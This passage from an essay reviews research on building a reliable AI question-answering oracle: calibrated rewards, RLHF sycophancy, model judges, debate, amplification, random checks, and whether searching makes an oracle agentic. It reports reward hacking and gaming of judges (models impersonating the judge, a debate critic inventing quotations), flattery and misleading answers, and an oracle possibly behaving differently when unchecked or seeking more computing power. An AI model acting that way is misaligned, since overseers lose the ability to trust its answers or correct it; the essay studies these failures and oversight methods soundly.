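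Despite these faults, the method works well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 mathematics problems and raised its accuracy on mathematics tests from 56.1% to 72.9%. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model and only 5,000 competition problems. About three hours of training on eight processors raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 71.6% to 79.8%. Most of the gain came from a drop in reasoning errors, from 26.6% to 19.6% of answers; formatting errors had accounted for only 1.8% to begin with. The same method, used on a much larger scale, produced "reasoning models" such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Damani and colleagues credit such models with many of the recent advances in the field.

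### Rewarding models for knowing when they are right

Plain right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing in training just as they do in tests. Damani and colleagues therefore had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from its reward:

$$R = \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}} - (q - \mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}})^2$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both parts of the score are necessary, because with the penalty alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Under the combined score, an answer with probability $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average if the model states its confidence honestly. A 60% chance of being right gives 0.36 and a 30% chance gives 0.09, so the model does best by choosing the likelier answer and stating its confidence honestly.

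Some proper scoring rules don't work here. The logarithmic score, for example, penalizes a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would then score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would score 0, so the model would learn to give wrong answers on purpose.

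Damani and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. They trained one set of models on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. With the plain reward, calibration error was 0.37. Adding the Brier penalty cut it to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). In mathematics, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. They also gave the models trained on paragraph questions six tests on other material, where the error was 0.40 for the untrained model, 0.46 with the plain reward and 0.21 with the Brier penalty. The improvement in calibration evidently carries over to some extent, although an average gap of 21 percentage points is still large. Later work, such as *RL-ARC* (2026), builds on this reward.

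*TruthRL* (2025) describes training that scores abstention directly, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an expression of uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. During training, abstention rose on one group of questions and fell on another, so the model wasn't just learning to abstain more often.

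Teaching a model to follow any threshold it is given is harder. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model on prompts with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, when it should have answered more at the lower threshold. A version trained on four thresholds got the order right, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, that version answered 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. This was one small model and one training recipe, so the skill may still be teachable, but the result shows that a system can look cautious in a test and stop being cautious when someone changes the wording of the prompt.

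### Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

If training a model on checkable subjects, such as mathematics, made it better at everything, an oracle's builders wouldn't need a checker for every subject.

The improvement from training on checkable answers does spread to neighboring tasks. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that training on some algebra tasks improved performance by 11.7% on an algebra task left out of training, with a gain of 6.3% in arithmetic. More surprisingly, Yin and colleagues found that training on mathematics raised the model's score on a programming test from 58.5% to 82.9%, even though the training set contained almost no programming.

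The gains are less reliable on tasks further from the training material. The same model's score on graduate-level science questions stayed at 43.4%. A model that trained on checkable questions from several subjects, mostly in science and engineering, dropped to 38.9%, but the test has 198 questions, so the difference is nine answers and could be chance. In open-ended conversation, training on mathematics raised the model's win rate on one benchmark from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on conversations, scored by a learned judge instead of a checker, raised it to 61.2%. This benchmark measures which reply a judge prefers, so it is weak evidence about whether the replies were true.

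The effect also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues offer an explanation in which a model first chooses a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. In their view, training strengthens the strategies that work in mathematics and weakens the others, so it helps with another subject only if that subject needs the same strategies. In the Qwen model's solutions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 before training to 2.66 after. But in 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the untrained model's sixteen attempts at the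 same question.

Gains from reinforcement learning at least transfer to other areas better than gains from the main alternative, training the model to imitate worked solutions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open models and found that those trained by reinforcement transferred their gains in mathematics more successfully. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found that reinforcement does less damage to other skills, but that gains outside mathematics remain limited.

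An older experiment shows how unevenly skills can spread to new tasks. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) explained the rules of an obscure programming language with eight commands to several models, then set them simple tasks in it. OpenAI's o1, which had been trained extensively with reinforcement learning, wrote a correct program to print a two-letter word 64–71% of the time, while no other model passed 13%. Yet o1 sorted a list of five items only 1% of the time, and in a second obscure language it did no better than GPT-4o. These models are now well out of date, and most of the other experiments here used small ones. Larger and newer systems may transfer their skills more widely, but the evidence does not support relying on that.

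### How much of the reward demand do checkers meet?

Training can use a different checker for each kind of question, so a reward signal that covers every subject doesn't require one all-purpose judge of accuracy, which may well be as hard to build as general intelligence. A proof checker can score answers about proofs, and a gauge in the market square can score answers about the river, though neither is intelligent or can check the other's subject. Wherever such checkers exist, the reward signal is much easier to provide than Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's claim about accuracy suggests.

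However, checkers can't score answers to every question a town council might ask. They could score answers to "Will the square flood this week?" and "Does this program calculate the water level correctly?", and to "When did we last repair the wall?" if somebody kept the records. They couldn't score answers to "Why did the square flood in 1950?" if the evidence has gone, or to "Should we spend the money on the wall or the school?" Even when an answer can be checked, the check usually covers only part of what makes it good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that rewards based on such checks capture "only a narrow notion of quality". For example, a proof can be valid but unreadable, and an oracle's answers also need to be understandable. For explanations and advice, the oracle's builders would have to hope that skill carries over from the checkable subjects, or rely on people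 or other models to judge the answers.

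## What can score answers that people cannot check?

A judge who cannot check an answer can reward only what looks right. Suppose an oracle tells a town council that its flood wall will last fifty more years, and attaches forty pages of calculations. If nobody on the council can follow them, a convincing wrong answer will score as well as a convincing right one. Training strengthens whatever earns approval, so the system can learn to give convincing wrong answers without intending to deceive anyone.

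### Training on human approval

The usual way to train on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Trainers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can learn that preference. The result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example from an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. When a user claimed to feel like both a "god" and a "prophet", the model replied that this was "incredibly powerful".

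Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes this worse. Suppose a councillor wrongly believes that the wall was rebuilt last year. The untrained model agrees with probability $p$, and the reward model scores agreement $d$ points higher than correction. In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers get the same score and all corrections get the same score, training changes the probability of agreement to

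$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\beta d}}{p\,e^{\beta d} + 1 - p}$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly training favors high scores. If the model agreed 30% of the time before training and agreement scores one point higher than correction, it will agree 54% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 76% at $\beta = 2$. If correction scores one point higher instead, agreement falls to 14% at $\beta = 1$.

To find out which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues added a user's false belief to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy increased on questions where agreement had scored higher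 and decreased on the rest. So approval training produces flattery on a large minority of questions like these. They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief. This is sensible when trainers know which beliefs are false, but they don't know that for answers they can't check.

Approval can also reward answers that mislead without flattering. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), recruited evaluators judged answers to reading questions and programming problems for which the researchers knew the correct answers. Training made the answers more convincing even when they were wrong. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the same training increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which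 means misleading people with literally true statements.

### Models as judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. A model can score answers on any subject, but models trained this way learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes an experiment in which small models answered school mathematics problems with little room to reason, and a judge marked their answers without seeing the correct ones. During training, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the errors.

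*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar experiment with twelve pairings of small models and judges. No pairing improved accuracy by more than four percentage points. The best judge accepted 16–22% of wrong answers at the start of training and about half of them late in training, while the other judges ended up accepting 76–99%. One accepted answer had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three children (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Training with the correct answers instead of a judge raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points but gave no clear gain for the smaller one, so the judges were not the only obstacle.

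Larger models do this too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as judge. The model learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge. About 90% of its answers contained such remarks when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by the time it was 60% complete.

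Model judges do better when the answers have not been trained to score well with them, although how much better is disputed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with experts. It asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. Of the 6,749 participants, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. No model judge had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts on any of these (1 would be perfect agreement). The models gave almost every idea a moderately good score, whereas the experts rated weak ideas harshly.

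Bao and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on the ratings. Given two hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist had rated higher 62–69% of the time, depending on the field and the quality being rated. The best existing reward model did so 49–55% of the time. Independent reviewers of conference papers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, but they were doing a slightly different task, so the comparison doesn't establish that the model is a better judge than a scientist.

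The judges in that study were older models, and two smaller studies are more favorable to model judges. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a model judge matched individual experts' choices 68% of the time, compared with 58% for experts matching each other, but on only ten pairs of reports. *IdeaScientist* (2026) found that its three best judges' scores correlated at 0.51–0.59 with the average of two experts' scores, while the two experts correlated at 0.56 with each other. This comparison slightly favors the models, because averaging removes some of the noise in each expert's scores. A third expert as good as the other two should correlate at about 0.63 with their average.

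Matching the experts is also a fairly weak test when they disagree this much. For an oracle meant to answer better than any expert, the important cases are those the judge couldn't solve. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) looked for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut, and found that judges miss such shortcuts on problems they couldn't solve themselves.

### Splitting a hard question into easier ones

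In 2018, Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification as a way to train models on questions whose answers people cannot check. It builds a training signal for a hard question out of answers to easier ones. A person splits the hard question into parts, and copies of the current model answer each part. The person combines their answers, and trainers teach the model to give the combined answer directly. The improved model can then help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. In each round, the person and the copies together should be able to judge more than the person could alone. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a short account of the method.

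The council's question about its wall might split into how high the river will rise, how strong the wall is, and how well the town will maintain it. Suppose each of these splits three ways again, and so on for four levels. That gives 3⁴ = 81 small questions at the bottom, called leaves. If the model answers each leaf correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that all 81 are right is

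$$0.99^{81} \approx 0.44$$

So a method that is almost always right on easy questions would get at least one leaf wrong more than half the time, before counting any mistakes in splitting the question or combining the answers. The 44% figure is pessimistic for the final answer, because some wrong leaves won't affect it. Having the model answer each leaf three times and taking the majority could also help. This would cut the error rate per leaf from 1% to about 0.03% and raise the chance that all are right to 98%. But this again assumes independent errors, and three copies of one model will probably make many of the same mistakes.

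The bigger doubt is that some hard questions may not split this way. The 2018 experiments used small algorithmic problems that people already knew how to split. An engineer's sense that something about a wall looks wrong may not split into 81 questions that a novice could answer.

### Letting two systems argue

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the same year, avoids checking most of the leaves. One system, the proposer, answers the question and supports its answer with three claims. A second system, the critic, picks one claim to challenge as false. The proposer defends that claim with three more, the critic picks again, and after four choices they reach a single leaf. The judge checks that leaf and declares a winner, and each system's reward depends on the result.

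If the answer is wrong, there should be a false claim at every level, and a good enough critic can trace them down to the lowest one. The judge then has to check only one claim at that level instead of all 81, and will decide correctly 99% of the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to software. The dispute might narrow from whether the change works to which version of a library is installed, which a person can quickly look up without understanding the rest of the code.

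Debate theorists model human judgment as an oracle in the older sense of a black box that the debaters and the judge's procedure can query, as in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026). They aim to solve hard problems with few queries. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, how much of the debate the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size, so making the problem a thousand times larger adds a fixed amount of reading.

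Debate's weak point is that the critic may be unable to find the false claim. A dishonest proposer can break an easy question into claims so difficult that the critic can't tell which one is false, even when it's clear that one of them is. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem, and it appeared in early debate experiments as well as in theory.

In prover-estimator debate, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. It gives a probability for each of the proposer's claims, and the proposer must pick one and argue that the estimate is too high or too low. If neither side can find a mistake, the critic wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest critic can win on average against a false argument with about as much computation as its opponent uses. An honest proposer can also win, provided that it has a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in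 the probabilities of its claims. (The 2025 proof defined stability wrongly, and a version from July 2026 corrects it.)

An argument that needs all 81 leaves to be true would probably be unstable, since lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% can reduce the chance that they all hold to 44%. The judge would reject such an argument even if it were correct. Rejecting it is reasonable for safety, but it means that training could not reward some true answers.

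Experiments have given debate moderate support. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model to play both proposer and critic. Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, then fell as the model learned to fool the judge. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%. The critic raised the peak slightly, but preventing the later fall is more useful, because trainers who can't check the answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

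The critic also cheated. Without a word limit, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the proposer's solution. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

Debate may also help human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) collected 507 judgments from people who chose between a true and a false statement on scientific topics they were unlikely to know. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one statement, whether true or false, made no real difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

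An accuracy of 57.6% is still a poor training signal, because guessing would be right half the time. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote reached 65.3%. When models judged the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

### Asking what the model already knows

Amplification and debate both try to help the judge. Eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that the Alignment Research Center set out in 2021, starts instead from the idea that the system may already represent the truth internally. Suppose a predictor forecasts what the cameras on the flood wall will show. To do this well, it probably has to represent whether the wall is cracked. Trainers could build a reporter, a second program that reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as "Is the wall cracked?"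 They would train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, then use it on cases where people don't.

But two different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates what the predictor represents about the wall, and the other works out what a person watching the camera footage would believe. Their answers differ only when the person would be wrong, for example because someone has taped a photograph of an intact wall over the lens. People would label those cases wrongly, so adding them to the training set would favor the reporter that imitates people. The 2021 report describes several ways to favor the translator and a possible failure of each.

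Some experimental evidence suggests that the translator can be found anyway. In 2023 Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal numbers could usually still recover the right answer. The best recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the classifier. This is encouraging, but the researchers had trained the errors into the models themselves and knew the correct answers, so it is less clear what would happen with a system that knew things no person did. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI would partly address this by changing how the predictor is trained.

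### Checking a random sample

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a simpler method, in which the oracle's owners ask only questions whose answers they could in principle check, and verify a random sample of those answers. For example, the council could ask whether there is a cavity under the wall, because it could dig there to find out, even though it can't afford to dig everywhere.

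Random checks can help train an oracle as well as test it. If trainers check one answer in a hundred, chosen at random after the oracle has replied, and count each result a hundred times, the average reward is the same as if they had checked every answer. The reward is noisier, but because trainers check fewer answers, each check can be slow and expensive. They can therefore use checkable rewards for many questions that no program could mark.

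If the sample is used as a test and 1,000 independent checks find no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. At a true error rate of $p$, the chance of finding no errors is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%.

That is a good result for most purposes, but the test could miss errors that are rare and very harmful. An oracle that is wrong once in 10,000 answers has a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 checks. Over 100,000 answers it would make about ten mistakes, and one of them might be about the flood wall. The test counts all errors equally, regardless of how much harm they would do. The council would need about three million checks without an error to show, with the same confidence, that the error rate is below one in a million.

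The calculation also assumes that the oracle will keep behaving as it did in the sample. If it answers differently once the checks stop, or on questions it recognizes as too expensive to check, the sample gives no information about those answers. Sampling at random throughout the oracle's use helps with the first problem, but it helps with the second only if the owners pay for some of the expensive checks.

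### Does the judge have to be as capable as the oracle?

A judge probably doesn't need to be as capable as the model it scores, at least where a dispute can end in something the judge can check. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment solved 66.7% of the validation problems, yet the model it helped train reached 74.7%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a much wider gap on a set of logic puzzles, where Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5%. Adding a critic still improved Flash's marking of Pro's answers by 14 points, on a score that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

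The judge still has to be good enough to use the critic's help. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the critic improved the judge's marking in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Wang likewise found that models in training fooled better judges less deeply, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's own quality from that of its advantage over the model.

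All of these training results come from mathematics, code and logic puzzles, where the researchers could determine the correct answer. Nobody can do that for "Should we spend the money on the wall or the school?" Debate might settle the factual parts, such as the cost of a flood. The rest depends on how much the residents value each project, which a more capable judge would not necessarily know better than they do.

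The judge can also be a person. People already have general intelligence, so an oracle's builders don't have to build a generally intelligent judge first. But they lack a way to apply human judgment to millions of answers without training the system to exploit the weaknesses in that judgment. This is a serious obstacle to building a reliable universal oracle, but anyone training a general intelligence to do work that people can't check would face it too.

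## Does searching and reasoning in several steps turn an oracle into an agent?

Third, a universal oracle must search and reason in several steps. If only a system that plans and pursues goals can do this well, building such an oracle includes much of the work of building an agent, and restricting its output to answers may not make it much safer.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose the town council asks its oracle, "If the river rose as high as it did in 1950, would it come over the flood wall?" The oracle first interprets the question, which is presumably about today's wall, not the one that stood in 1950. It then plans searches for the river's peak in 1950 and the height of the wall. It retrieves a newspaper report that puts the peak at 5 meters, a river authority record that puts it at 5.2 meters, and drawings that show a wall 5.5 meters high. It weighs the two sources for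 the peak and uses the authority's figure. It infers that the river would stop 30 centimeters below the top of the wall.

The oracle then checks, and finds in a footnote to the record that the authority moved its gauge in 1971. It searches again and finds that the new gauge measures from a point 40 centimeters lower. The drawings use the new gauge, on which the 1950 peak would have read 5.6 meters, so the river would come over the wall by 10 centimeters. The oracle still has to decide whether to stop or keep looking.

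The search about the gauge could not have been on the original list, because nothing the oracle read before the footnote suggested it was needed. A system limited to a fixed list of searches would have given the wrong answer, even though its sources were good.

Mistakes also accumulate. If four steps each succeed 90% of the time and all of them have to be right, the chance of a correct answer is $0.9^4 \approx 0.66$. Now suppose the system notices every error and tries that step once more, and that the two attempts are independent. A step then fails only 1% of the time, and the chance of a correct answer rises to

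$$(1-0.1^2)^4 = 0.99^4 \approx 0.96$$

Over twenty steps, the chance is 12% without retries and 82% with them.

Both assumptions are optimistic. If the system notices only half of its errors, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time, and all four succeed 80% of the time. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, since a system that overlooks a footnote once will probably overlook it again. Checking still clearly helps a lot, and a system that checks its work has to act differently depending on what it finds.

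### Watson's fixed pipeline

IBM's Watson went through most of these stages in a few seconds. *Building the Watson Team*, by project leader David Ferrucci (2013), dates Watson's winning *Jeopardy!* match to January 14, 2011, a month before the broadcast. The Computing Community Consortium (2011), a body that promotes computing research, reported from a talk by Ferrucci that the precision of IBM's 2007 system had levelled off at 14%. Precision is the share of attempted questions that a player answers correctly. Winning human players usually managed 85–95%.

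*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) explains how Watson broke a question into parts. One clue asked which of the four countries without diplomatic relations with the United States was farthest north. Watson could treat this as two questions, first which countries they were (Bhutan, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to the paper) and then which of them was farthest north. It tried several such readings of a clue in parallel.

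Watson then searched a stored collection of text for possible answers and searched again for evidence about them. More than 100 methods of analysis scored the evidence, according to slides from IBM (2010), and a learned model combined the scores into a confidence for each answer. One question involved hundreds of possible answers, thousands of pieces of evidence and hundreds of thousands of scores, according to another presentation from IBM (2010). This took about two seconds on 2,880 processor cores.

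The rules of *Jeopardy!* penalize wrong answers, so Watson also had to decide whether to answer at all. Ferrucci and colleagues wanted it to be able to answer about 70% of questions with more than 80% precision. They illustrate the value of good confidence estimates with an imaginary system that gets 40% of all questions right. If its confidence estimates perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, it could answer only the half it was most confident about and get 80% of those right. With uninformative estimates, it would be right 40% of the time however few questions it answered.

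IBM's Watson shows that a system can search and reason in several steps without directing its own work. It ran a second search because its programmers had put one at that point in the program. It could not search the live web or decide to spend more time on a particular source. IBM also gave Watson strategies for betting and choosing clues to help it win Jeopardy!, which made it more like an agent, but Ferrucci and colleagues measured its question answering separately.

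### Models trained to search

In newer systems, the model itself decides what to look up. OpenAI's Deep Research, released in February 2025, can spend up to half an hour browsing before it writes a report. Bowen Jin and colleagues published a smaller open system, Search-R1, the same year. Their model writes out its reasoning and can write a search query at any point. An ordinary program runs the query and adds the results to the text, and the model continues until it answers.

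Search-R1 trains a model on questions with checkable answers and rewards only the final answer, without labels for good searches. When an attempt succeeds, training makes the model's queries and other writing more likely, but leaves out the text returned by the search engine. Over many questions, the model can learn to rephrase a query that found nothing, or to look up one fact before another. It no longer fits the picture of an oracle that takes a single action, because each query changes what the model knows when it chooses the next one.

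Both reasoning and tools can raise the same model's score considerably. Humanity's Last Exam is a test of 2,500 difficult questions written by experts in many academic subjects. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 scored 6.3% on it when answering directly, 24.8% when it reasoned first, and 35.2% when it could also search the web and run code. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40.0% without tools and 53.1% with them. Neither model is current, but the comparisons are useful because each holds the model fixed. (Some of the gain from searching could come from finding the test's own answers online, although the companies try to block pages that contain them.)

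Access to a search engine does little for a model that is bad at using one. On BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of facts that are hard to find but easy to confirm, GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it. Deep Research, which was trained to search, scored 51.5%. Part of the difference comes from its stronger underlying model, but o1, an earlier reasoning model that could not browse, scored only 9.9%.

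The table compares who or what makes the decisions at each stage. A stage counts as involving a choice if the system selects among alternatives and its selection affects what it finds out or does next.

| Stage | Watson | A model trained to search |
|---|---|---|
| Interpret | Tries several readings in parallel | Picks a reading and can revise it |
| Plan searches | Follows its programmers' procedure | Writes each query after reading earlier results |
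| Retrieve | Searches a stored collection | Has an ordinary program run the query |
| Weigh sources | Combines scores with a learned model | Compares sources in its written reasoning |
| Infer | Ranks the possible answers | Picks a line of reasoning to pursue |
| Check | Gathers evidence at a set point | Decides what to check, and whether to |
| Stop | Ends after a set sequence, then answers if confident enough | Decides when it has enough |

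Retrieval is the only stage that involves no choice in either system. Watson makes most of its choices at the end, when it selects an answer and decides whether to give it. The search-trained model makes them at almost every stage, and its choices in planning, checking and stopping most resemble an agent's work on a project.

### When is an oracle "agentic"?

In *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, Jie Wang (2026) offers a formal definition that starts from a "stationary" oracle, which draws its reply from the same probability distribution every time it receives the same query. A stationary oracle may be internally complex. For example, a system that always retrieves documents and then writes an answer still counts as stationary if the procedure is fixed in advance.

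An oracle is agentic if it can direct its own work toward a goal, has access to an environment, or both. Directing its own work includes breaking the goal into parts, judging partial results, revising its plan and deciding when to stop. The environment may be files, databases or the web, and read-only access is enough. In Wang's notation, the reply then depends on the query $q$, a hidden state $h$, which can carry over from one query to the next, and the state of the environment $e$.

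By this definition, Watson's question answering was roughly stationary, since it followed a set procedure over a stored collection. A search-trained model is agentic on both counts. So searching and reasoning don't have to make an oracle agentic, but the way the best recent systems search and reason does.

Wang groups a program that reads a changing weather page with one that can delete files, because neither one's behavior depends on the query alone. This makes sense for analyzing the resources that computations use, but it is less useful for judging safety. The difference between reading and writing matters enormously to someone worried about an AI acting in the world. While it works on a question, a search-trained model is also an agent in the sense used in the oracle debate, but the outcome it pursues may be only a good answer.

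Wang's analysis of "goal loss" shows why it matters whether an oracle can change its environment. When a stationary oracle gives a wrong reply, usually the only consequence is that it needs another query. An agentic oracle that can change its environment may take an action that puts the goal permanently out of reach. Suppose a task needs ten actions, and each has a 2% chance of ruining it for good. Then no amount of retrying can raise the chance of success above $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%. Retrying worked in the four-step search because the oracle could go back, which an oracle that only reads can nearly always do.

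### Yudkowsky's case that answering takes optimization

In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky tried to explain why people overlook the goals involved in answering a question. Someone who is asked the time and replies "7:30" doesn't feel that they have pursued a goal. But they wanted to answer, and they did it by glancing at a watch they had bought, using skills they had been acquiring since infancy. People take all this for granted in each other, so answering seems possible without it, but the builders of an oracle would have to supply it.

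Yudkowsky argues that the goal of answering produces subgoals, such as choosing efficient methods and improving the oracle's own code. He measures the power of this optimization process by how small a target it can hit in a large space of possibilities. Almost every arrangement of a computer's memory produces nonsense, so a machine that reliably gives superintelligent answers is hitting a very small target. He accepts that people can quibble over the word "goal", but insists that the machine must be optimizing and that powerful optimization is dangerous to be near. For example, a badly specified oracle might fill the universe with tiny users asking tiny, easy questions.

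He did not claim that an oracle was impossible. His claim was that it is very hard to specify a machine that does nothing to the world except answer questions as its programmers intended. He illustrates this with a proposal he had heard, to assign infinite negative utility to any other effect. A running computer moves electrons, and its hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on everything nearby. Every option therefore has some chance $p > 0$ of a forbidden effect, and its expected utility is

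$$p \times (-\infty) + (1-p)\,u = -\infty$$

where $u$ is the finite value of a good answer. All options come out equally bad, so the goal gives the machine no reason to prefer any of them. A finite penalty would avoid this, but then somebody has to define which effects count and how much.

The small-target argument doesn't show that a system has goals. A pocket calculator multiplying two large numbers may return the one correct answer out of ten billion possible ones, and nobody thinks it wants anything. Yudkowsky could reply that the calculator's designers did the optimizing in advance, whereas a universal oracle must do much of its own because its designers can't foresee every question. He would be right, and models trained to search already do some of this optimizing. But selecting computations doesn't imply caring about what happens in the world.

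### From choosing searches to wanting things

The gap is easiest to see in a case where we can calculate the value of a search. Suppose the oracle again thinks there is a 70% chance of a flood this week, and its score is the Brier penalty. If it answers now, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. It could instead look up a gauge upstream. With probability 5/7 the reading will raise its forecast to 90%, and with probability 2/7 it will lower it to 20%. The expected penalty after looking is

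$$\tfrac{5}{7}(0.9 \times 0.1) + \tfrac{2}{7}(0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.11$$

Searching lowers the expected penalty by 0.10, so it is worthwhile if the search itself adds less than that to the penalty. The oracle can use this rule to plan its searches and decide when to stop. It chooses actions by their expected consequences, but the only consequence in the calculation is its own penalty. It has no preference about whether the square floods or the council believes the forecast.

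Concluding that an oracle would try to change the world requires a further premise, most plausibly that thinking uses resources. An oracle that can notice "I don't know enough about this gauge" can perhaps also notice "I could answer better with more computing power", and it may be difficult to train the first ability without the second. If it then treats getting more computing power as another useful step, its pursuit of accuracy gives it a reason to act on the world. Scoring answers for accuracy can also create such a reason directly, when an answer influences the event it predicts.

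Whether an oracle would take that step depends on which options it considers. A search process can improve by considering more kinds of action or by choosing better among the same kinds. Chess programs have improved enormously while still considering only chess moves. If an oracle's options are queries and lines of reasoning, it might likewise improve mainly by choosing better queries. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a chess program can represent only chess, while an oracle that can answer questions about computers must be able to represent computers and who controls them. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't directly reward taking control of a computer, but it rewards any method that produces correct answers, including methods the designers didn't think of.

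### Are subtasks goals?

A common reply to Yudkowsky is that the subtasks an oracle needs are not goals. A program that calculates an average first adds up the numbers, but it has no tendency to find the total another way if the addition fails. On this view, a complex system can do something very specific because it is built to do only that, without being a general problem-solver constrained by a goal. Most software also does nothing until somebody uses it.

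We can test the distinction by looking at what happens when a step fails. If a search finds nothing, a fixed pipeline continues with whatever it has, while a model trained to search will often try different words, then a different source, then a different way of working out the fact. This persistence is much of what people mean by having a goal, and it is why such models score better. The reply therefore works for Watson but is much weaker for its successors. It still applies to them in part, because a search-trained model that runs only from question to answer can pursue the answer persistently without having any goal that lasts beyond it.

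### Does answering new questions require exploration?

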